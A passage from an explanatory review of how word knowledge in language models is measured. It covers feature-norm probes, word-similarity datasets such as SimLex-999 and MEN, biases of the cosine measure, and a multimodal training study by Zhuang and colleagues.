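The most widely used norms are older ones, which the psychologist Ken McRae and his colleagues published in 2005. They cover 541 living and nonliving things and include a feature only if at least five of 30 people listed it. Under that rule, they list four legs for a turtle but not flippers. Devereux and colleagues publish every feature that at least two people gave, so users can choose their own cut-off. Their first release covers 638 things.

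The two collections share 415 things. With a cut-off of five for both, and categories such as *is a bird* left out, the British lists averaged 14.4 features per thing and McRae's 12.2. The two counts correlated at only 0.35, so two groups doing nearly the same task agreed only loosely about which things have many features. The choice of words also matters, since *dandelion* was the only flower in McRae's list, which made *is a flower* look unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies, sunflowers and pansies.

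Both collections cover concrete objects. Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell (2019), in *English semantic feature production norms*, extended the method to 4,436 words, about 27 percent of them adjectives and verbs, by combining new lists with several older collections, including McRae's. Online workers saw a sample list for *duck* and then wrote their own for other words. The researchers broke the answers into single words and reduced them to their roots, so *four legs* became two features, *four* and *leg*. They kept a feature if at least 16 percent of people gave it or if it was among the word's top five, which left an average of 6.6 features per word. Single-word features are easy to count, but they don't show how a feature relates to the thing, so *eat* is the same feature for a lion, which eats, as for an apple, which is eaten.

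In 2016, the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and his colleagues chose 65 properties in advance instead of asking people to list them. The properties cover the senses, movement, emotion and more abstract matters, and people rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each one applied to each of 535 words. Every word therefore has a value for every property, which is not true of collections of lists.

### Predicting 3,981 features from 100 numbers

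Zhuang and colleagues use the Buchanan norms, which contain 3,981 features. They drop late-learned words, as in the relations test, which leaves 3,554 words. They split these 80–10–10, as for parts of speech, but make two random splits instead of four. The probe predicts how many people gave each feature for a word, and most of these counts are zero.

An ordinary linear probe would need a weight for every combination of the 768 vector numbers and the 3,981 features, about three million in all, and it would have only 2,843 training words. Zhuang and colleagues use partial least squares regression, which makes the features share most of what the probe learns. Let each row of *X* be the vector of one training word, and let the same row of *Y* hold the strengths of its features. The method first looks for two lists of weights, *w* and *c*, each of length 1, that maximise

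Cov(*Xw*, *Yc*).

*Xw* gives each word a single number computed from its vector, and *Yc* gives it one computed from its features, so the method looks for the pattern in the vectors that goes most closely with some pattern in the features. If *wing*, *feather*, *beak* and *fly* tend to occur together, *c* may put a large weight on all four. The method then subtracts what this component explains and looks for the next one, stopping at 100 components. The prediction for each feature is a weighted sum of the word's 100 component values.

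If people listed *k* features for a test word, Zhuang and colleagues take the *k* features with the highest predictions and score the word by the fraction of these that people listed. For example, if people list *fruit*, *red*, *eat*, *tree* and *sweet* for *apple*, *k* is 5. If the probe's top five are *fruit*, *juice*, *sweet*, *eat* and *green*, three match and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The final result is the average over the test words.

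The paper calls this measure mean average precision, but it is precision at *k*. Average precision also depends on where the correct answers come in the ranking. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rank at which the probe reaches its *i*-th correct feature, then

AP = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>k</sup> *i* / *r<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose the probe in the example ranks *fruit* 1st, *sweet* 3rd, *eat* 4th, *red* 8th and *tree* 10th. Then AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/8 + 5/10) / 5 = 0.68. If the three matches in the top five were at ranks 3, 4 and 5 instead, AP would fall to 0.49, but precision at *k* would still be 0.6. The MIT scores and average precision from another study are therefore different quantities and can't be compared directly.

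Precision at *k* is also lenient in that it gives the probe the number of features each word has. A probe that learned nothing from the vectors would still score above zero, because it would predict the average strength of each feature and so give every word the same list of common features, some of which would be right.

With small amounts of training data, models that learned each word as a label for pictures predicted features better than models trained on captions alone, whereas learning from pictures helped little or not at all with parts of speech and lexical relations. At 15 million tokens, the two kinds of model scored about the same overall, but the more concrete a word was, the better the picture models did relative to the caption models. At 50 million tokens, the caption models did as well or better.

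### What people leave out

The probe's two wrong answers in the invented example, *juice* and *green*, are reasonable things to say about apples and count as errors only because nobody listed them. The main flaw in using feature norms as labels is that a zero can mean either that the property is false or that it is true but people didn't mention it. With McRae's cut-off, *has flippers* and *has wheels* are both labelled zero for *turtle*.

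When people list a thing's properties, they most often leave out the obvious ones. They write down that a dog has a tail, but not that it has a liver. Buchanan and colleagues warn against treating the lists as an exact record of what someone knows, since they contain the salient features that people can recall. Someone given the word *dog* may also describe their own pet.

Because of the false zeros, the probe learns during training to predict low values for properties that things do have, and it loses credit during testing when it correctly predicts those properties. It therefore learns something closer to which properties people mention than to which properties things have.

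Property lists that leave out obvious facts are still fine for some purposes. Zhuang and colleagues want to know whether models learn words as people do, and what people find worth mentioning is part of that. But a low score can't show that a model's vectors lack the omitted facts. A high score may also be easier to get than it looks. People leave out obvious facts when they write texts too, so a vector built from text could match the lists partly because both omit the same things.

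As a remedy, Buchanan and colleagues suggest asking people directly how well each feature applies to each word. This would be hard to do for the MIT suite, whose words and features form about 14 million pairs, each needing several raters. Binder's design is practical because its 535 words and 65 properties make fewer than 35,000 pairs.

### Wings or birds?

Even with better labels, a probe can score well on a property without detecting it. Suppose that 40 things on a list have wings, and 34 of them are birds. A probe that has only learned to recognise birds will predict "has wings" for those 34 and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 34/40 = 0.85, which gives an F1 of 0.92. That score suggests that the vectors represent wings, even though the probe is wrong about every bat, bee and aeroplane.

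Partial least squares makes this shortcut especially likely. With 100 components for 3,981 features, it has to rely on groups of features that occur together, such as *wing*, *feather* and *beak*, which birds all have. A large share of any score on this test could therefore come from information about a word's category.

In *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers to predict properties of concrete nouns from four kinds of word vectors. F1 averaged 0.73 for categories, such as whether something is an animal, but was at most 0.37 for attributes such as size and colour, which cut across categories. If the vectors mostly record categories, a property like *has feathers* will look well represented and one like *is yellow* will not.

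In *Are Distributional Representations Ready for the Real World?*, Lucy and Gauthier (2017) used the McRae and CSLB norms and similarly found that standard word vectors failed to predict many of the perceptual features that people list most readily. These failures were associated with errors in predicting how similar people find two words.

*Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) has the best design of the three studies. Sommerauer and Fokkens paid people to judge whether properties applied, so their negative examples really lacked the property. They also guessed a word's properties without a trained classifier, from how close its whole vector lay to the vectors of known examples. If a classifier can find a property that this comparison misses, the property is more likely to have some trace of its own in the vector. By this test,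 the vectors seemed to capture *dangerous* but not colours. Whether something is dangerous affects how people and animals behave, and so what people write about them.

The three studies used pre-BERT models, which gave a word the same vector in every sentence, and recorded only whether a perceptual property applied. Results with graded ratings suggest that text carries more information about the senses than those studies found. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026), for instance, predictions from text-based vectors had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings, though they did worse for taste and smell than for sight and hearing.

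### BERT before and after pictures

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Semantic Space by Grounding Language to Vision with Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning*, asked how many properties BERT's vectors miss and whether pictures supply them. They trained BERT further on captioned photographs, so that a caption's vectors matched its own photograph better than others. A second version also learned to predict how objects in a picture relate, such as an elephant standing in a pond. They then discarded the visual part and tested the language part alone.

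The labels came from the CSLB norms. Of the 2,725 features, they kept the 390 that applied to at least five of the 638 things. For each feature they trained a yes-or-no classifier with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which sets a weight to exactly zero unless it improves the fit enough. They chose the penalty's strength by predicting each word's label with a classifier trained on the other words.

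| Model | Features it could not predict, out of 390 |
|---|---|
| BERT | 230 |
| BERT trained with captioned pictures | 143 |
| The same, with relations between objects | 129 |

The improvement was clearest for the 156 visual features, such as *has wheels* and *has pages*, and smaller for features describing how things are used and what category they belong to.

The figure of 230 probably overstates what BERT lacks, because Zhang and colleagues gave BERT each word without a sentence and used its last layer. Vulić and colleagues had already found that lower layers and vectors averaged over sentences hold more word knowledge. The F1 scores are probably too high as a measure of how well the classifiers would do on new words. After fixing the penalty, Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier on all 638 words and computed its F1 on those same words. The comparison also doesn't separate the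 effect of pictures from the effect of extra training on captions, which mention many everyday objects.

Categories could also explain part of the gain. Before the extra training, the 15 words closest to *boat* in BERT's vectors included *skeleton*, *nation* and *men*. Afterwards, all 15 were types of water transport or related words. In general, the training drew words from the same category closer together, and that alone would make *has wheels* easier to predict, since most things with wheels are vehicles. Things that have wheels but aren't vehicles, such as a suitcase or an office chair, would be more informative test cases.

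### Asking models for the ratings

A chatbot can produce the norms directly, without a probe. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCRIBE* with Binder's 65 properties. They prompted four open models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly each property applied to a word, and averaged the four ratings.

For Binder's 535 words, the models' averaged ratings correlated at 0.77 with people's. Individual models ranged from 0.61 (Mistral 7B) to 0.74 (Llama 3.1 70B). These are good results for models that are now far from the best available, but they are not conclusive, because Binder's ratings have been public since 2016 and the models may have seen some of them in training.

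The second half of the study doesn't have that weakness, because it uses new ratings. Norms give one value per word, but people's judgements depend on the sentence. A knife seems more harmful in *he cut himself with a knife* than in *he chopped vegetables with a knife*. For each of 323 pairs of a word and a property, Kolling and colleagues had a language model write one sentence meant to weaken the property and one meant to strengthen it. Then 921 people gave nearly 12,000 ratings.

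| Condition | People's mean rating | Models' mean rating | Correlation | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence that weakens the property | 2.67 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Word alone | 3.23 | 2.18 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Sentence that strengthens the property | 4.23 | 3.54 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The last column adjusts for disagreement between people. The average of eight raters still contains some noise, so even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with it. Kolling and colleagues estimate the highest possible correlation as the square root of the raters' reliability. The models reached 75 to 81 percent of this limit.

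People's ratings moved by 1.56 points on average between the two kinds of sentence, a quarter of the scale. The sentences were designed to have that effect, so ordinary text would probably shift ratings less. Still, a single list or rating for *knife* is an average over many uses. The models' ratings moved in the same direction and by a similar amount, although they were lower than people's throughout. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the sentences and was one of the four raters, and it may detect its own hints unusually easily.

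Ratings also show that people agree only loosely about properties. The reliability of a single person's rating was only 0.40 for words alone and about 0.25 for words in sentences. None of the feature-prediction scores above comes with a ceiling based on agreement between people, which would make the scores much easier to interpret. The closest substitute is from Buchanan and colleagues, who compared the property lists that two research groups had collected for the same words. The cosine between a word's list in their own data and its list in McRae's averaged 0.67, where identical lists would score 1.

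### Hot ovens and cold cellars

Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) avoided the omission problem in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, where they were checking a method for measuring stereotypes. They searched McRae's norms for pairs of opposite features, such as *hot* and *cold*, and used only things for which people had listed one or the other. If people listed *hot* for *oven*, then *cold* can fairly be counted as a wrong answer rather than something they forgot to mention.

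For each thing they wrote two sentences, *The oven is hot* and *The oven is cold*, and computed the log-probability of each ending, divided by its number of tokens. If *x* is that value for *hot* and *y* is the value for *cold*, the model's preference for *hot* is

*q* = e<sup>x</sup> / (e<sup>x</sup> + e<sup>y</sup>).

They then checked whether *q* separated the things people call hot from the things people call cold. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hot thing gets a higher *q* than a randomly chosen cold one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. All nine model versions did well across 12 pairs of opposites.

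The opposites also limit the category shortcut, at least for a fridge and an oven, which a model could not separate if it knew only that both are kitchen appliances. But the test is small. The median pair of opposites has 17 things, and *hot* and *cold* have ten, including a doorknob and a projector, so at most 25 comparisons decide the score for that pair. Some pairs also don't make sense. The list for *warm* and *cool* has 15 entries, nearly all clothes, and Stepanova and colleagues admit that even a person would struggle to put them in order.

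### Beautiful, soft and good

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) uses opposites to read properties directly from the vectors, again with no probe trained on human answers. It draws on a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as *soft–hard* and *beautiful–ugly*. An average of 24 people rated each word on each of the 32 scales used in the study.

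They computed a vector for each word from four prompts, such as *Tell me about* followed by the word. For each scale they took ten pairs of opposites, for example *good* and *bad*, *great* and *terrible*, subtracted the second vector from the first in each pair, and averaged the ten differences:

axis = (1/10) Σ<sub>j=1</sub><sup>10</sup> (positive<sub>j</sub> − negative<sub>j</sub>).

A word's position along this axis serves as the model's rating of the word. In Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, these positions correlated with people's ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The smaller model did slightly better. Nothing in the procedure was fitted to the survey, so a probe can't have memorised the answers, although preliminary tests did guide the choice of layer.

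But these properties also allow a shortcut, similar to the one with birds. People's ratings on different scales are correlated. For example, people tend to give high ratings for goodness to words they find beautiful. Research since the 1950s has repeatedly reduced such ratings to three broad dimensions, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. The models' axes overlap too. The top three directions accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation between the 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one. If the axes were unrelated, any three directions would account for about 9 percent.

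Kozlowski and Boutyline also changed the vectors to test whether the overlap affects the models' answers. They moved a word's vector along one axis, then had the model choose between the two ends of another scale. The answers shifted by an amount that depended on the cosine between the two axes. In their illustration, moving the vector for "piano" toward "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call a piano soft. These side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the intended scale.

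People make the same associations, so in one sense this is a success for the models. But it also means that a high correlation on *soft–hard* could come partly from a general sense of what is pleasant. Testing this would require scoring the scale on words for which softness and pleasantness don't go together, such as *diamond*, which is hard but beautiful, and *slug*, which is soft but not beautiful.

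## Do models rate word similarity as people do?

A cup and a mug share nearly all the properties that people list for either, so people rate the two words as very similar. Researchers have collected thousands of such ratings and compare them with how close together a model places the same words. This test needs no probe, but the score depends heavily on what the raters thought they were judging and on quirks of the measure of closeness.

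### From two vectors to one score

For each pair of words, the researcher takes the two vectors *u* and *v* and computes their cosine:

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), where ‖*u*‖ = √(Σ<sub>i</sub> *u<sub>i</sub>*²).

Cosines run from −1 to 1 and ratings often from 0 to 10, so the researcher compares only the order of the pairs. If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between a pair's rank among the ratings and its rank among the cosines, and no pairs are tied, the Spearman correlation over *n* pairs is

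ρ = 1 − 6 Σ<sub>i</sub> *d<sub>i</sub>*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The ratings below come from SimLex-999, but the cosines are invented.

| Word pair | People's rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 9.40 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| attention, awareness | 8.73 | 2 | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| win, dominate | 5.68 | 3 | 0.38 | 5 | 4 |
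| leave, enter | 1.38 | 4 | 0.66 | 2 | 4 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | 5 | 0.62 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The score is low mostly because the model places two pairs of opposites close together. If the raters had treated opposites as closely related and ranked them second and third, the same five cosines would have given ρ = 1.

### What the raters judged

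The raters for the older collections did treat opposites as similar. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) describes how 13 people rated 153 word pairs and 16 people rated the other 200. They scored how related the two words were from 0 to 10, with instructions to treat opposites as similar. *Coffee* and *cup* scored 6.8, higher than *car* and *train*.

MEN has 3,000 word pairs, mostly of concrete nouns. Its makers chose words that are common both on web pages and as picture labels. Crowd workers saw two pairs at a time and picked the more related one. Workers compared each pair 50 times with randomly chosen others, and its score is the number of times they picked it. They picked *sun* and *sunlight* all 50 times and never picked *zebra* and *bakery*, according to *Language with Vision* (2022).

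Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, objected that ratings like those in WordSim-353 penalise a model for learning that coffee and cups are very different things. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first word that another word brought to mind, and added 99 pairs with no such association. They asked 500 Americans to rate only how similar the words were. The instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as synonyms, and *car* and *tyre* as words that are related but not similar. *Clothes* and *closet* are rated 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999, while *coast* and *shore* are rated about 9 in both.

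To check that the instructions made the difference, Hill and colleagues had 100 new raters score the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex rules. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Another team had earlier sorted the WordSim pairs into a similarity set and a relatedness set, and put the unrelated pairs in both. The correlation between the new and old ratings was 0.73 on the similarity set and 0.38 on the relatedness set.

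SimLex has only 222 verb pairs. *SimVerb-3500* (Gerz, Vulić and colleagues, 2016) used SimLex's guidelines to collect more than 65,000 ratings of 3,500 verb pairs from 843 people. The raters were told to give opposites low scores. *Reply* and *respond* got 9.79, *walk* and *crawl* 2.32, and *stay* and *leave* 0.17.

### One model, several scores

The same vectors can score well or badly depending on the human ratings used to test them. Emerson and Copestake (2016), in *Functional Distributional Semantics*, trained word2vec on subjects, verbs and objects from Wikipedia sentences. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.61 on the WordSim similarity set, 0.44 on SimLex nouns, 0.24 on the WordSim relatedness set and 0.18 on SimLex verbs. Emerson and Copestake wanted a low relatedness score because they were trying to capture similarity, but someone building a search engine might want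 a high one.

Hill and colleagues found that all the models they tested matched people better on MEN and WordSim-353 than on SimLex-999, where scores ranged from about 0.10 to 0.41. The models did even worse on the 333 SimLex pairs with the strongest associations. One would expect this of models that learn from words occurring together, since *coffee* and *cup* often share a sentence but aren't similar in meaning.

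A model's score depends on which word pairs are tested, even when the instructions stay the same. One text-based model in the SimVerb study scored 0.54 on SimLex's verb pairs and 0.33 on SimVerb's. The drop appears to come from SimVerb's wider range of verbs. Differences between raters don't explain it, because the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91 on the pairs they share. The size of the list doesn't either, because random samples of 222 SimVerb pairs gave the model nearly the same score as the whole collection.

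### The MIT version

Zhuang and colleagues use MEN for their main test, so the "word similarity" test in their suite really measures relatedness. As in their other tests, they drop late-learned words, which leaves 2,057 pairs. They compute the cosine for each pair at every layer, correlate the cosines with the MEN scores, and report the highest correlation across layers.

Choosing the layer on the test pairs inflates the score, as it does for probes, but with 2,057 pairs and seven layers the inflation is probably no more than about 0.02. MEN is split into 2,000 development pairs and 1,000 test pairs, so the layer could have been chosen on the development pairs and scored on the test pairs.

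Their own comparison also shows that a single correlation with human ratings can hide differences between models. A model that learned words only from pictures and one that learned only from captions matched people about equally well on MEN. Yet their judgements correlated at only 0.70 with each other, while copies of the same model with different random starts correlated at 0.92 or more. The two models were making different mistakes, and the picture-trained models did worse on verbs and colour words.

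### When a few numbers decide the cosine

The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term for each dimension, or position in the vector, and some terms can be much larger than the others. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each dimension's average contribution to the cosine between randomly chosen tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, a single dimension contributed more than 99 percent.

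In XLNet's last layer, that dimension averages 180, while the other 767 average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squares of those 767 values sum to roughly 460, and the square of 180 is 32,400. If that dimension were exactly 180 for every word, any two words would have a cosine of about 32,400 / 32,860, or 0.99, however different their meanings.

A constant like that would have little effect on a Spearman correlation, because it would raise all the cosines together and mostly preserve their order. But the large dimensions also vary from token to token. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table gives the results.

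| Vectors | Without the top dimension | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| BERT, input | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

At layer 11 of BERT, the cosine depends almost entirely on one of the 768 dimensions. The dimensions that dominate the cosine tend to vary with a token's position in the text and whether it is punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel set dimensions to zero one at a time and found that these are not the ones that matter most to the model's predictions.

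Their remedy is to standardise each dimension before computing the cosine, which means subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation:

*z<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − mean<sub>i</sub>) / sd<sub>i</sub>.

With plain cosines, the last layers of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet show little or no correlation with human ratings. Standardising the vectors brings the cosines closer to human ratings, and the later layers no longer fall behind. Vulić and colleagues reported that BERT's lower layers do better on similarity, but some of that advantage may come from the measure rather than from what the layers represent. The same doubt applies to the MIT test, which uses plain cosines, so its best layer may be the one least distorted by dimensions with large values.

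### Frequent words and split words

Word frequency also affects the cosine. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT vectors underestimate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of senses a word has. In older static vectors, words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify, according to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016). A survey, *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), describes a correction that discounts the length of a word's vector according to its frequency, and reports that this correction removes the underestimate for frequent words.

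People seem to be much less sensitive to word frequency than models are. In the SimVerb study, every model did better on pairs of frequent verbs than on pairs of rare ones, and the difference was largest for models trained only on text. The spread of the human ratings was about 1.3 points in every frequency group.

Words that the model reads in several pieces cause a different problem. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) compared split words with whole ones in BERT and other models. Pairs of split words generally got higher cosines than pairs with at least one whole word. If a test list mixes the two kinds, the model will therefore rank some pairs too high because of how it splits words. Averaging the vectors of the pieces usually worked best, whereas the MIT suite uses the vector of the last piece. Even with averaging, split words often had worse vectors than whole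 words, though having more pieces didn't necessarily make them worse.

### Word tables during training

These distortions mostly affect later layers, so the cosine is safer to use on the table that gives each token its starting vector. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked this table as two open models were trained, using 153 saved copies of Pythia (12 billion parameters) and 186 of OLMo (7 billion). They used only words that are a single token.

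To keep dimensions with very large values from dominating the result, they compared two vectors by the rank order of their numbers instead of by the cosine. They repeated the similarity tests with the cosine and got nearly identical results, which fits the finding that BERT's input vectors have no dominant dimension.

The match with SimLex-999 came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps, and OLMo gave very similar results. But the vectors kept changing long afterwards. The words whose vectors moved closest together after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as *neutrino* and *neutrinos*. SimLex-999 doesn't test these, because its word pairs are fairly ordinary. The vectors of words with similar frequency also moved steadily closer together throughout training. The vectors of the 100 most frequent words lost the pattern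 of their random starting values, but those of less frequent words never quite did.

At the end of training, Pythia's table correlated at 0.56 with the WordSim similarity set and at 0.21 with the relatedness set. For GloVe, an older method that builds static vectors from counts of words occurring together, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. So the rule from 2014 that text-trained vectors capture relatedness better than similarity doesn't hold for these tables. A language model can compute in its later layers that *car* goes with *road*, so its table may not have to encode this. The study didn't test those layers. Papadimitriou and Prince describe their general method as using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that usually gives lower values than Spearman's, so their figures are best compared with each other.

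### How high can a score go?

People disagree about similarity too, and researchers use that disagreement to decide what counts as a good score. They either correlate each rater with every other rater and average the results, or correlate each rater with the mean of all the others. Gerz and colleagues collected these figures in 2016, along with the best scores any model had reached:

| Collection | Rater with rater | Rater with mean of others | Best model | Best model using text alone |
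|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim, similarity set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

The model scores are historical. For example, a commercial model in Ranjan's tests reached 0.69 on SimLex-999. The best model overall on SimLex and SimVerb in 2016 also used a paraphrase database and lists of synonyms and opposites, which nearly supply the answers.

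Papers often call the agreement between raters a ceiling, but a model can legitimately pass it. The model has to match the mean of many ratings, which is much less noisy than the rating of one person. If each rating is a shared value plus independent personal noise, and two raters correlate at *r*, then the mean of *n* raters has a reliability of

*R* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

and the highest possible correlation with that mean is √*R*, the rule that Kolling and colleagues used for their ceilings. Each SimLex pair has at least 36 raters, so with *r* = 0.67 the reliability is 0.987 and the true ceiling is about 0.99. A score of 0.70 therefore means that the model predicts the group's opinion better than one typical rater predicts another's, and still leaves plenty of room above it.

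Models have scored above the upper limit estimated for MEN from human ratings. Two of its makers rated all 3,000 pairs. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, and the average of their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the MEN scores. They took 0.84 as the upper limit for a model. ACL's *MEN Test Collection (State of the art)* lists a score of 0.867 on the test pairs. Agreement figures also depend on which raters are kept. Hill and colleagues dropped 99 of their 500 raters, some for agreeing too little with the rest, and this raises the agreement among those who stayed.

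People's similarity ratings may also reflect more than meaning. Jacobs and Kinder (2018) concluded in *Features of word similarity* that they do, after trying to predict the ratings of 888 SimLex pairs. With six measures of distance in WordNet, a method based on decision trees explained 31 percent of the variation in pairs it hadn't trained on. Adding features such as word length, emotional tone and how beautiful a word sounds raised this to 49 percent. But the same features raised a small neural network's result only from 31 to 36 percent and did not improve linear regression. Jacobs and Kinder also tuned their methods on all the pairs, including the test pairs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

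### Which one doesn't belong?

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Hill and colleagues had to shift the ratings of 32 people by a point because they consistently rated higher or lower than the rest. An odd-one-out test has no scale. The participant sees three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a hammer, and picks the one that fits least, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The third object determines which properties count. If a lion replaces the hammer, the dog may become the odd one out.

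A model's vectors can supply an answer too. If *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of objects *i* and *j*, the usual rule gives the probability that *k* is the odd one out as

e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>ik</sub></sup> + e<sup>s<sub>jk</sub></sup>).

Random guessing is right a third of the time. Alternatively, a researcher can simply put the question to a chatbot.

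The best-known collection covers 1,854 objects, which form more than a billion possible triples, too many to test them all. Researchers therefore collect choices for a sample of triples and fit a short vector to each object so that the vectors predict the choices. Martin Hebart and colleagues did this with people in 2020 and found that many of the vectors' dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being an animal or being made of metal.

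In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also accepts images, and fitted 66 dimensions to them. The objects fell into groups much like those in the human data, and most of the dimensions were again easy to interpret.

Such a result concerns a model's choices, and the cosines between its internal vectors may not agree with people equally well. In the eight models that Schiekiera and colleagues tested, the similarities measured from choices and from vectors agreed only moderately.

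## What does a whole suite show that one test cannot?

Two models can get the same score on a similarity test and still rate different pairs of words as similar, as two of the MIT models did on MEN. A researcher with only that test would call them equally good. Zhuang and colleagues ran several tests to find out which parts of word knowledge a model learns better with pictures, and the answer differed from test to test.

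Their question came from child development. Children hear around a million sentences in their first three years, while the language models of 2023 learned from tens of billions. But sighted children also see many of the things that people talk about. If pictures supply information about words that a small amount of text lacks, a model trained on both should need less text to learn words.

### Three ways to add pictures

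The training data came from a public collection of captioned images. The smallest training set had 4,300 image-caption pairs with 64,000 words of captions, and the largest had 2.1 million pairs with 32 million words. All the models used the same six-layer design for the text network. Training made 200 passes over the smallest set and 10 over the largest, so a model with "100,000 tokens" of data processed about 20 million.

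To turn the pictures into vectors, Zhuang and colleagues used a vision network that had already learned from unlabelled photographs, and kept it fixed. They then tried three published methods of combining picture and text, and trained small versions of each from scratch:

- CLIP computes one vector for the text and one for the picture, and trains the text network to match the right pairs. If *s<sub>ik</sub>* is the match between text *i* and picture *k* in a batch of 512 pairs, the model tries to lower −log(e<sup>s<sub>ii</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>s<sub>ik</sub></sup>), and does the same with the roles of text and picture swapped. It never predicts a next word.
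- GIT puts the picture's vector in front of the caption, as if it were the first token, and then predicts the caption token by token.
- Flamingo adds extra layers between the text layers. Through these, each token can draw on the picture while the model predicts the next one.

The models got text in two main forms, whole captions or single words. A picture captioned *a dog on a beach* gave the single-word models *dog* and *beach* as separate labels. Zhuang and colleagues wanted these models to learn from the pictures and not from neighbouring words. The text-only models learned to predict the captions without the pictures. The word-only baseline had to guess single words after a start marker, so it could learn only how frequent words are.

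### Where pictures helped

The table compares three of the set-ups with models trained on the captions alone.

| Test | Pictures with single words (CLIP) | Pictures with captions (GIT) | Pictures with captions (Flamingo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Better with little data | About the same | No better |
| Listed properties | Better with little data | About the same | No better |
| Lexical relations | Worse | About the same | No better |
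| Parts of speech | Worse, barely above the word-only baseline | About the same | Better with little data |
| Fitting contexts | Not tested | About the same | Worse |
| Brain responses | Not tested | About the same | Better with little data |

Pictures with single words helped on two tests, but by 50 million tokens the text-only models did as well or better on both. This pattern makes sense, because a photograph of a dog shows a lot about what dogs look like and where they turn up, but it can't show that *dog* is a noun or that *hot* is the opposite of *cold*.

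More surprisingly, models given both pictures and captions hardly ever did better than models given captions alone. CLIP even did much worse with whole captions than with single words. Zhuang and colleagues also tried labels of up to three neighbouring words, but neither CLIP nor GIT combined pictures and text well enough to beat the text-only models. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of information compete in current models.

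However, the single-word models may have learned from more than what the pictures show. *Dog* and *beach* from the same caption are both trained towards the same picture vector, so the model can learn indirectly that the two words occur together. An experiment with other vision networks is consistent with this. A network with random weights, which can't recognise anything, still gave results well above nothing, though networks trained on photographs did better. So what a picture shows does matter, but some of the gain on relatedness, a test of which words belong together, may come from words sharing a caption.

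A newer version of the vision network gave slightly higher scores. Training the vision network along with the text network raised the scores for relatedness and listed properties, although the gain levelled off with more data.

### Equal scores, different judgements

Zhuang and colleagues took three models that had done about equally well on MEN after training on all 2.1 million pairs, and correlated the models' similarity scores with one another instead of with human judgements.

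| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Text-only with another random start of itself | 0.96 |
| Pictures with single words (CLIP), another random start | 0.92 |
| Pictures with captions (GIT) and text-only | 0.95 |
| Pictures with single words (CLIP) and text-only | 0.70 |

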